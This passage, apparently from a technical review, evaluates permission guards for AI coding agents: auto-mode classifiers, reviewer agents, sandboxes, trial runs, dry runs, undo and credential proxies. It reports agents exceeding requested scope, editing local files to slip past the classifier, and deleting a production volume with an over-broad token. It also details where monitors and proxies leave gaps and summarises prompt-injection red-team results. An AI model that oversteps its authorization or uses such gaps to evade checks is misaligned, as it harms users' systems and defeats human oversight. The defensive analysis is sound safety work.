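The vendor's policy determines some decisions that look like the model's judgment. The default rules that Willison quoted on 24 March 2026 blocked direct pushes to `main`, `master` or the repository's default branch, on the grounds that they bypass review. The currently documented rules allow pushes to any branch of the working repository, including the default branch, except for the force pushes and deployment branches mentioned earlier.

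Anthropic made this change in at least two steps. Its documentation says that before version 2.1.211 the classifier allowed pushes to the working branch and to branches Claude had created. It also allowed routine pushes to the default branch, so Anthropic must have relaxed its ban on pushes to that branch after launch. Version 2.1.211, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.211* (2026) dates to 15 July 2026, removed the remaining limits on ordinary pushes, along with a default entry that treated `main` and `master` as protected.

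Either policy is defensible, because a developer working alone may push to `main` all day, while on a team that deploys from `main` the same push releases software to customers. Anthropic's new default suits the solo developer, and a team that wants the old behavior now has to add a rule. The change also makes tests harder to compare. Qu and colleagues' benchmark counts a push to `main` as out of scope, although auto mode now allows it by design. Anthropic's March error rates apply to the earlier, stricter policy.

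### The case for making auto mode the default

People who answer many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Many developers also avoided prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

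Anthropic (2026) set 14 August as the date for making auto mode the default. Its main evidence was a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research firm. The testers worked in a practice environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing.) The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

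| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the test conditions favored the classifier. Testers had no code or customers of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read carefully than a developer at work. A classifier can also catch a clearly dangerous command in the middle of an unrelated task more easily than an action that a vague request might cover. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large to dismiss for those reasons. The study is strong evidence that routinely clicking through permission prompts is poor protection, but weaker evidence that auto mode protects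 well.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is closer to real work, but the developers chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of sessions in each group.

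Two outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never received. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios in which a web page or other outside source contained hostile instructions, and ran each scenario ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even with every permission check off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had very little to stop beyond what the models themselves resisted.

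Anthropic still recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Chad Kunsman, a satisfied customer and cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode and checks every call by hand when he works on Terraform, AWS or live APIs. This advice seems to conflict with the study in which people caught so little, but both could be right if people read a few important prompts more carefully than a long run of trivial ones. The decline in the testers' catch rate over a session suggests this, although even their early rate was only 17%.

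Willison objects to the approach itself because a model may classify the same command differently on different occasions. He prefers a sandbox that predictably limits access to files and network connections. That is reasonable for preventing local damage, but a sandbox that permits access to a server can't check whether the user asked for a particular deletion there.

### Tests with ambiguous requests

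*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest published test of auto mode. It appeared in April, before auto mode became the default. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might cover and whether they concerned a low-risk or high-risk system. One request named the exact job, while another was only a remark that a stale job "could use attention". Each simulated system contained similar targets that the agent had no permission to touch. A fixed rule based on ticket number, owner and environment determined which targets the user had authorized.

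Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. A stronger Claude model judged each action against the list of authorized targets, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

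The difference between the rows comes from file edits, which skip the classifier. The simulated cluster and storage kept their records in files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it edited those files directly, and auto mode allowed the edits. Ji and colleagues consider this their most important finding. It matters less for most remote systems, since editing a local file doesn't normally delete anything from Amazon's storage, but it matters when a team's automation reads a configuration file from the repository and changes the servers to match.

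The 70.3% figure is the more useful one for remote writes. It is far above Anthropic's 17%, but the tests measure different things, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work, while this benchmark deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The result suggests that auto mode often misses a routine command aimed at the wrong one of several similar targets. It missed 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions, all of them git commands that reached the classifier. Part of the reason may be that the classifier doesn't see tool output, which is often where the agent learns who owns what.

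Auto mode only slightly raised the share of whole tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. The rate rose most for tasks that involved restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%, because the classifier stopped unauthorized restarts in production. It also blocked 13 of the 40 safe actions in those tasks.

These results are from an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since given more information. Later independent tests may not describe the shipped product either. For example, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with a guard called Caper, but it ran the classifier on a substitute model, gpt-5.6-luna.

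*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a larger study, tested the agents instead of the guard. It used 69 kinds of operational task, each worded in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much harm a mistake could do. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, paired with various models in five combinations, ran the prompts with all confirmations off. Fixed checks then compared the state of each simulated system before and after.

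When agents acted, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. They either changed something the user hadn't meant or used a broader operation than the task needed. An unclear target reduced safety the most. Of the runs with an action, 67.9% were fully safe when the request identified the target exactly, but only 8.6% were when the description was vaguest. The possible harm had little effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on low-risk systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones.

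The models in this test were mostly small ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may guess less. But if agents aren't more careful when the stakes are higher, a guard that reads requests has to be, and it should check the target as closely as the action. Developers can help by naming the exact branch, job or database. Agents can help by asking questions, but some rarely do. Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked one in 1.7% of its runs in OpenCode.

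### Codex's reviewer

By default, OpenAI's Codex agent runs in a sandbox where it can edit files in its workspace and run local commands, but it has no network access. To run a command that needs more access, the agent must request permission to leave the sandbox. When the Auto-review feature is on, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the developer. The reviewing agent doesn't check anything the sandbox already allows.

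Few actions need a review under this arrangement. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the developer would have faced 720 prompts.

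| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Most actions other than reads, project edits and commands with a narrow allow rule | Requests to exceed the sandbox or other permission limits |
| Tool output | Withheld | Included where relevant |
| The agent's messages to the user | Withheld | Included |
| The agent's hidden reasoning | Withheld | Withheld |
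| When denials stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

The two reviewers have different weaknesses because they treat tool output differently. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. It could find out who owns a job before approving its cancellation, but it may also read hostile text in tool output. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. The underlying model differed from Anthropic's, so we can't tell from the test how much the extra text contributed. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published those figures.

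OpenAI's Codex reviewer also has to judge consent. *Running Codex safely* explains that it may approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it. On synthetic cases of overeager behavior, the reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions it should have, a miss rate of 9.7%. This isn't evidence that it beats auto mode, because Anthropic's 17% came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and don't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

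Codex's protection against remote writes depends on the sandbox settings. With the network off, an agent has to request permission to run `git push` or delete a database through `curl`, and the reviewer can compare the command with the user's request. If a developer has opened the network for an API or written a rule that lets every `curl` command run outside the sandbox, the same deletion needs no permission and never reaches the reviewer.

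## Sandboxes, trial runs and undo

A sandbox with no network access stops every remote write, since its commands can't reach the server. Few developers can block the network for long, because the agent needs packages, documentation and colleagues' latest commits. Once someone allows access to a few hosts, the sandbox can't distinguish between commands that read data on those hosts and commands that change it. Trial runs and undo are two attempts to recover some of the lost protection.

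### What a network sandbox decides

A network sandbox controls which addresses a command can connect to, but not what the command does there. The sandbox for the code editor Zed's own agent is typical. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, it blocks outbound connections by default. When a command needs one, the developer can allow a particular host, such as `github.com`, for a single action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently.

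Suppose a developer permanently allows `github.com` so that the agent can download a public library. `git push` connects to the same host on the same port, so the permission also covers pushes, including those that delete remote branches. The download needs no credential, but a push succeeds only if git can find one that GitHub accepts. Zed's sandbox lets commands read most of the disk, which would normally include a token that git has saved in plain text in `~/.git-credentials`. A credential in a password store may be harder to reach, because the sandbox blocks the local sockets through which programs contact some of these stores.

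Zed's sandbox blocks `git commit`, a harmless local command, but probably lets `git push` change a remote branch. Sandboxed commands can read the project's `.git` folder but can never write to it, so a commit fails. A push mostly reads that folder, so git should be able to move the branch on GitHub and fail only at the last step, when it tries to update the local record of the remote branch.

Choosing which hosts a sandbox allows helps a little. GitHub serves its API from `api.github.com`, so an allowlist with only `github.com` permits `git push` but blocks `gh pr merge`. A host list can't separate `npm install` from `npm publish`, because both use the same registry host by default. On Windows, Zed's sandbox can only allow all network access or none.

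### Caper: run the command, then decide

Caper, the guard that *Shall We Approve?* introduced in October 2026, bases its decision on what a command does when it runs. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. For each shell command, Caper goes through these steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command with the network off. A tracing program records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. Caper holds back the command's output, so the agent doesn't receive it yet.
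3. It reduces the trace to a short report. The report lists changed files, attempted connections, reads of credentials and what the command printed. For small text files it includes the changed lines. For a connection, it gives the destination, the process that tried to connect and the files that process had already read.
4. A language model receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
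5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps the changes and the agent gets the output. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests a routine dependency check. The trace showed that the script read `.env` and then tried to connect to outside addresses, which failed because the network was off. The model blocked the command, although nothing in the command's text was suspicious.

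The overhead is fairly small. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace. The model takes about three seconds to decide, and the snapshot and tracing add about half a second to an allowed command.

### How well Caper worked

The first of Caper's two tests uses the benchmark from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 716 tasks in small software projects. Each task contains a trap. In some, a project file or a tool's output contains hostile instructions. In others, a note or setting in the project shows that the obvious way to do the job is dangerous. The remaining tasks have no attacker and no warning, only a safe way to do the job and a tempting but unsafe one. For example, an agent asked to clear one project's old build files can move just those files or use a faster tool that empties a cache shared with other projects. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models,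 and even in this last group of tasks the models caused harm in 68.3% of the runs in which they made any progress.

The second test, YoloFS-Ext, checks whether a guard can distinguish a harmful command from a harmless one that looks the same. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as deploying a project by running `./run.sh`. The command does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request didn't mention. Each task has a safe twin with the same request, command and project files, except that the code it runs does no harm, so blocking the twin is a mistake. The harmful code is a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source.

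The table gives the share of tasks that ended in harm and the share of safe twins that each guard wrongly blocked.

| Guard | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper as a Claude Code hook | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 3.9% of the twins, so it did not distinguish between them. This is expected of a guard that reads the command and the request, since both are the same in each pair. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in only one of the 102 twins.

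A further experiment shows how much of this comes from observing a command's effects. When Caper's model had the whole conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8% of the twins. When a model read the scripts first and predicted what the command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but the guard still blocked 61.8% of the twins, so a model that has to guess can be safe by refusing a great deal. With observed effects, the guard blocked 1.0% of the twins.

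These results call for some caution because Caper's own developers built YoloFS-Ext, and every harm in it is a change to a local file, which is what Caper observes best. They also revised SABER's automatic scoring to remove false alarms. The ranking is the same under the original scoring, with rates of 9.0% for Caper, 16.0% for auto mode, 16.9% for CARE and 22.9% with no approval. Auto mode ran with a substitute classifier model. The fairest comparison is probably between auto mode and the Claude Code hook, because both used the same agent and the same model for decisions. The gain on SABER is smaller in that comparison, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

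Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent safely completed, from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6%. The harm figures don't show this drop. With Caper, more runs ended with the agent declining or stopping to ask, which was no doubt right in some cases.

These results are much weaker evidence about remote systems than they seem. Caper's test used 682 of the SABER tasks. Only 66 of those are classed as outbound network, a category that covers fetching and running remote code as well as sending data out. The published percentages imply that 52 of the 66 counted towards the results. Harm occurred in 3 of the 52 with Caper, 5 with no approval and 10 with auto mode, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. SABER also replaces outside services with simulated ones, so no agent in the test could change a real server.

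### Why a rollback stops at the container

In another of Caper's recorded cases, a user asked the agent to run `make migrate`. The Makefile ran the migration and also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

Caper could detect this because the database was a file inside the container. If the database had been on another server, the trial run would have recorded a failed connection and no file changes. The model would have had to decide from the command and the Makefile alone, and it blocked most of the safe twins when it had only those.

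Turning the network on for the trial doesn't help, because the command can then change the remote system during the trial. *Shall We Approve?* acknowledges that rollback restores the container's files but doesn't undo anything that has already left the container. Suppose a command pushes a branch and the model then blocks the command. Caper would restore the snapshot, including git's local record of the remote branch, but the branch on the server would stay as the push left it. This is arguably worse than no rollback, because the agent would continue with a local record that no longer matches the server.

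With the network off, though, even an approved push fails. Caper runs each command once and keeps the result, so approving `git push` only keeps the failed push. *Shall We Approve?* suggests that a team could allow access to approved hosts such as package registries, because a rollback also removes whatever they send back. But an approved registry may also accept packages that the agent publishes, and a rollback wouldn't remove those from the registry.

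The paper's other suggestion is a recording proxy. During the trial, the container's traffic would go to a relay that writes down each request, answers it with a placeholder and forwards nothing. This would be a real improvement over a dead network. If `curl` sends the contents of `request.json`, the proxy records those contents, so the model can read a deletion that the command text didn't show. (To do this for encrypted requests, the proxy has to be able to decrypt them.)

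A proxy that returns placeholder answers can miss changes that depend on the server's real answers. Suppose a script asks Railway for a list of volumes and deletes the ones marked "staging". The proxy records the request for the list and returns an empty answer, so the script finds nothing to delete and stops. The report then shows one harmless read, although the same script would delete volumes on the real server. A git push has the same problem, because git needs the server's list of branches before it can work out what to send. If the placeholder isn't a valid list, git stops and the proxy never records the push.

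Even a full recording of a request can't show whether the server would accept the credential, whether a volume holds customer data, or what else the server would delete along with the volume. After approval, someone still has to send the real request. Forwarding the recorded copy works for a single request, but not for a script whose second request depends on the first reply. Running the script again with the network on may do something the trial didn't.

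### Dry runs

If the tool has a dry run, a mode that reports what an operation would change without changing it, running it against the real server can resolve some of these questions. Three common dry runs check quite different things.

| Dry run | What it checks | Which machine decides | What can change before the real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push --dry-run` | Which branches the push would create, move or delete | The developer's machine, using the server's current list of branches | A colleague may push to the same branch |
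| `terraform plan` | Which resources Terraform would create, change, replace or destroy | Usually the developer's machine, using data read from the cloud | The settings, the cloud resources or the data in them |
| `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | Whether the server would accept the change, and what it would store | The Kubernetes server | The stored object, the server's rules or the user's permissions |

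`git push --dry-run` connects to the server, presents the credential and compares branches, but sends no commits. Its output marks forced updates and deletions, which is useful when the command is a bare `git push`, whose effect depends on the repository's configuration. The server never receives the proposed change, so it doesn't apply its branch protection, and the real push may still fail. The dry run also doesn't show whether the push would start a deployment. It does run the repository's pre-push hook, so it can have local effects.

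If a colleague pushes after the dry run, a real force push can remove their commits from the branch. The option `--force-with-lease=feature:4e1b9c7` prevents this by allowing the push only if the server's `feature` branch still points to commit `4e1b9c7`. If a guard reads that commit from the dry run and then requires the option, its approval applies only to the branch state it checked.

**Terraform** gives the most useful preview of the three. It reads the current state of the resources from the cloud and lists the changes it would make, which it calls a plan. In the Cognito case, where edits to a settings file recreated a user pool (a store of user accounts), the plan would normally have marked the pool "must be replaced". Terraform can also export a plan in a structured format, so a guard can search it for deletions without interpreting on-screen text.

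The plan doesn't show how many accounts are in the pool, because Terraform manages the pool but doesn't track the accounts inside it. Planning mostly just reads from the cloud, so the real change may still fail because of a missing permission or a quota. Planning can also run programs if the project's files call for them, so a guard shouldn't treat `terraform plan` in an unfamiliar project as read-only.

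`terraform apply` on its own makes a new plan, and with `-auto-approve` it carries out that plan without anyone checking it. It is safer to save the plan to a file, check it and apply that file. Terraform then carries out the saved plan, unless its own record of the resources has changed since the plan was made. It may not detect a change that somebody made directly in the cloud's web console.

**Kubernetes**, a system for running programs in containers across many machines, can do most of the check on the server. With `--dry-run=server`, the server authenticates the user, checks permissions, fills in default values and applies the organization's admission rules, then discards the result where it would normally store it. This is much closer to a rehearsal than the other two. (With `--dry-run=client`, the command only prints what it would send, so a guard has to read the whole option.)

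Even so, the dry run doesn't show what would happen after the server stored the change. For example, deleting a namespace (a named group of resources) also deletes its contents. The dry run reports that the server would delete the namespace but doesn't list the programs and disk claims inside, because a separate process removes those after a real deletion.

A guard could run these previews itself before approving a command, which seems worth doing for Terraform, but it can't do this for most remote writes. A `curl` request has a dry run only if the service offers one. Flags also vary between commands, so `-n` means a dry run in `git push`, but in `git commit` it skips checks and still makes the commit. A preview can also be destructive, as with the Prisma comparison that wiped whatever database was at the shadow address.

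Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, suggested that services show the state an agent's action would produce and wait for the user to accept it. That would solve the problem, but every service provider would have to implement it, and a guard's developer can't do that for them.

### Compensating actions

*GoEX* mainly proposed that the agent act first and a person judge the result, on the grounds that people can assess an outcome more easily than a piece of code. This is tolerable only if the person can reverse a bad outcome. On a remote system, that usually means a compensating action, a second operation meant to reverse the effect of the first.

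GoEx, the system that Patil and colleagues built, pairs each action with an undo action. For a call to an online service, it first looks in a table of known reversals. If the table has no entry, a language model writes a reversal, and GoEx records whether that reversal worked. Each entry needs the details of the reversal as well as its name. For example, the undo for sending a Slack message has to specify which messages to delete, or it may remove too many.

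Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a reversal written by a model is not guaranteed to work, and describe their approach as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one mistake is too many if it deletes customer records. They also offer a stricter mode, in which developers fill in the table beforehand and the agent can use only operations with a listed reversal. This mode is more sensible for a production system, though it rules out a lot of useful work.

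GoEx can guarantee an undo in a database by leaving a change uncommitted until the user decides, but other users may have to wait for the unfinished change. The alternative is to commit at once and run a reverse operation later. GoEx tests that operation on a miniature database that a language model makes up from the table structure. This test can catch an obvious mistake, but it gives little evidence of how the operation would work on the real data. The reverse operation also works only if somebody saved the old values first.

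The same goes for git. The following sequence deletes a branch from a server in a way that the user can reverse:

```
git fetch origin feature
git branch saved-feature FETCH_HEAD
git push origin --delete feature
git push origin saved-feature:feature
```

The first line downloads the branch's latest commits, and the second keeps them under a local name. The third deletes the branch on the server. If the deletion was a mistake, the fourth restores the branch with the same commits.

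The sequence can still fail if a colleague pushes to the branch between the first line and the third, because the saved copy will lack the new commit. The lease option from the dry-run example guards against that, since git also applies it to deletions. The last line also needs a credential that can create branches, and the server has to accept the push.

Restoring a deleted branch doesn't necessarily reverse everything the deletion set off. GitHub closes an open pull request when someone deletes its branch, and pushing the branch back doesn't reopen it. If the team's hosting service deletes a preview database when a branch disappears, restoring the branch doesn't restore the data. The push may also start a new build or deployment. A guard should therefore count a compensating action as an undo only if its rules account for how the server responds to both the original action and the compensating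 one.

### A branch can come back, a secret can't

GoEx treats a Slack message as reversible because a program can delete it, and an email as irreversible because nobody can recall it once a short time has passed. This distinction hardly matters if the message contains a password, because anyone who has read it may still know the password after the message is deleted. In contrast, pushing the saved commits restores a deleted branch.

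Zhong, Liao and colleagues designed YoloFS, a file system for coding agents, after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). YoloFS keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.

This works reasonably well for files. In 11 tasks where a routine command secretly did damage, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. It accepted the changes in the other 3 because they looked like part of the job. In one of those 3, a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took that for normal behavior. The user could still have rejected those changes at the end.

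The larger test in *Shall We Approve?* was less favorable. Undo was effective when the agent used it, but the agent often didn't. In the 102 dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, the agent reversed something in 66, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

On SABER, YoloFS had a harm rate of 21.2%, slightly above the 19.7% with no approval. *Shall We Approve?* attributes this to credentials, which nobody can recall once a command has sent them. That explanation is only partly convincing. The difference is between 123 and 114 harmful outcomes in 580 tasks, which could be chance, and YoloFS ran in a different harness from the unguarded agent. The explanation also doesn't fit the breakdown by category very well, because YoloFS had almost twice as many cases of file destruction (13 against 7), which it should have been able to reverse.

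The breakdown does show that undo helps little with disclosure. In the 92 scored tasks about information leaks, harm occurred in 25 with no approval, 22 with YoloFS and 4 with Caper. With YoloFS, the agent sees a command's output before it decides whether to undo the command, so any secret the command printed is already in the conversation. Caper withholds the output until the model has approved the command.

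Zhong and colleagues had anticipated this, and their full design protects secrets with prompts rather than undo. When a command tries to open a protected file, such as an SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. If nobody answers in time, it refuses. The SABER test left out those prompts and the user's final review, so its result applies only to the undo part of YoloFS.

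## Guards at the credential, the network exit and the server

To change a remote system, a coding agent's command needs a credential that the server accepts, a connection to send the request, and a server that executes it. A guard at any of these points applies the same rules to requests from `curl`, a Makefile or a program the agent just wrote, even if a local guard misread the command or never checked it. But these guards usually have less information than the harness about what the user asked for, and someone has to set them up for each service the agent uses.

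### Token scope

A team can limit where a token works or what it can do there. Railway's tokens differ mostly in where they work. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token, plus OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act for them without giving it their password.

| Kind of access | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the PocketOS volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace | Yes |
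| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if it was for PocketOS's workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Probably only if it was for production |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user picks on a consent screen | Only if the user had shared that project with enough access |

The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume had found an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. In the current form, a user gets an account token by selecting "No workspace", which is the broadest option even though it sounds like the narrowest.

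A project token for staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage web domains, and none of the three would have given him that. Another customer later asked for a read-only token for an AI agent (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*), and the accepted answer was that Railway doesn't have one. Railway's tokens can be limited in where they work but not in which operations they permit, which may explain why Crane says Railway had no narrower tokens and Abdelwahab says it did.

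OAuth allows somewhat finer control. According to Railway's guide for agents and automated clients, a program can request viewer, member or admin access to the projects a user selects, but it can't get more access than the user has. A program that needs to make one kind of change still has to request a level that allows many others.

Other providers divide permissions much further. In January, Cloudflare (2026) added a token permission for ending users' login sessions that doesn't allow other changes to the organization's settings. It also has separate permissions for reading and changing user and group records. A team can build a token for one job from permissions like these, but it has to work out exactly which ones the job needs. Coarse scopes are therefore a fault in particular services, which a customer can fix only by putting another guard in front of the service.

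Old tokens can also bypass newer restrictions. Since August 2026, some of Railway's enterprise customers have been able to limit which projects each member can open. Railway's *Access groups* warns that these limits don't apply to workspace tokens, because a workspace token represents the workspace and not a person. An administrator could restrict every developer and still leave all the projects open to an agent that finds an old workspace token in a settings file.

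### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one left in a forgotten file soon becomes useless. Expiry offers much less protection against an agent that holds a current token, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A program can also keep renewing its access if the user has allowed that. If the user revokes the program's access, a token it already holds may work for up to another hour, whereas deleting an ordinary API token takes effect immediately.

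An agent that uses its developer's account can do everything the developer can, which may include switching off the server's protections. If the agent has its own account, the team can give it fewer rights and see in the server's records which changes it made. Many services already let a team create a separate account for a program.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that the agent present proof of its own identity along with the user's, so the company's login system can detect that the agent is acting for the user. A service outside the agent's sandbox holds the signing key and signs only for processes it started itself. When a session moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential that lasts for one task, and the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

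### Keys outside the agent's reach

An agent can use a credential without holding it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes Corvic Security Vault, which gives the agent's code a list of connectors, such as one for GitHub, but not their credentials. When the code sends a request through a connector, the vault adds the credential only if the request is going to that connector's declared host.

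*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, keeps the keys in a separate container next to each agent. An audit had found credentials in shell startup files, `.env` files and configuration files that any user on the machine could read. The container with the keys also limits where requests can go, how many the agent can send and how large they can be. Those limits would help against an agent that copies out a whole database, but a request to delete the database would be small enough to pass the size limit.

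As with a masked credential, the agent can still ask for any operation the key permits, unless something checks the request before the key is added to it.

### A proxy that reads requests

A proxy at the network exit can make that check. The proxies in this family vary, but the full sequence goes like this:

1. The sandbox blocks every outbound connection except those to the proxy.
2. A command opens an encrypted connection to, say, `api.example.com`. The proxy answers in the server's place with a certificate for that name, which it has signed with its own certificate authority.
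3. The command accepts the certificate, because the sandbox lists that authority as trusted. The proxy can now decrypt the request and read its method, path and body.
4. The proxy applies the team's policy and forwards, refuses or holds the request.
5. If it forwards the request, it replaces a placeholder with the real credential and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server, whose certificate it checks.
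6. It passes the server's reply back to the command.

A certificate authority that can impersonate any website is itself a risk, so these products keep it short-lived. In April, Cloudflare (2026) described a system that creates a separate temporary authority for each sandbox. *Credential proxy*, from the documentation for the secrets manager fnox, says that the authority's private key never leaves the program's memory. It also says that fnox puts the placeholder back if a server's reply repeats the real secret.

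Some programs keep their own list of trusted authorities and reject the proxy's certificate until someone configures them to trust it. Other traffic doesn't use HTTP. `psql` uses the database's own protocol, and git often connects through SSH. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a guard whose proxy decrypts web requests but can identify only the host and port of a raw connection. A team can handle git by switching its remotes to HTTPS. For databases, it needs a proxy that can parse SQL, or it can block direct connections and make the agent go through a service with a web API.

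A proxy also fails if the agent can bypass it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization gateway for agents, notes that a gateway governs only the tools routed through it, so a built-in shell tool might bypass it. The paper recommends making the gateway the network's only exit and using a broker to keep long-lived credentials off the agent's machine, so that a request that still gets around the gateway carries no credentials.

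### Why the proxy has to understand each API

The fnox proxy inserts the real secret only if a request's domain, method, path and header all match a rule. This works well for a service that gives each operation its own path. Railway's API uses a single path for every operation, so a proxy also has to parse the GraphQL in the body to tell a request that lists volumes from one that deletes them.

The April deletion went to `backboard.railway.app`, while Railway's documentation now gives `backboard.railway.com`. If both names work, a rule that blocks `volumeDelete` on one won't stop the same request sent to the other. A list of permitted requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the proxy then blocks any request not on the list.

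A proxy can allow Git fetches over HTTPS and refuse all pushes by checking only the request path. A fetch sends its data request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, and a push uses `git-receive-pack` (the names describe the server's side of the exchange). To allow only some pushes, the proxy has to read the list of branches at the start of the request body, which gives the old and new commit IDs for each. If the new ID is all zeros, the push deletes the branch. To recognize a force push, the proxy also needs enough of the repository's history to check whether the new commit builds on the old one.

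When Railway refuses a GraphQL request because the token lacks permission, it returns status 200, the normal code for success, and puts the refusal in the response body. A proxy that logged only status codes would record a refused deletion as a successful one.

Even a service that seems to have a narrow purpose may offer more than a team expects. A model provider's API, for example, can also offer file storage and a web search that runs on the provider's machines. An agent with access to that search could reach the web without sending any web traffic through a team's proxy. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a system for running coding-agent benchmarks, whose general proxy checks only the destination of a request. SplitBench sends requests for the model provider's API through a separate relay, which adds the credential and by default forwards only requests to run the model.

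### Tests of request policies

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a guard of this kind with fixed policies. For each service, software called a connector translates a call into an operation, a resource and the fields involved. The data's owner limits what any agent may do, and the policy for a particular agent can only tighten that limit. The guard can also hold a call for a decision outside the agent, and it refuses the call if no decision comes in time.

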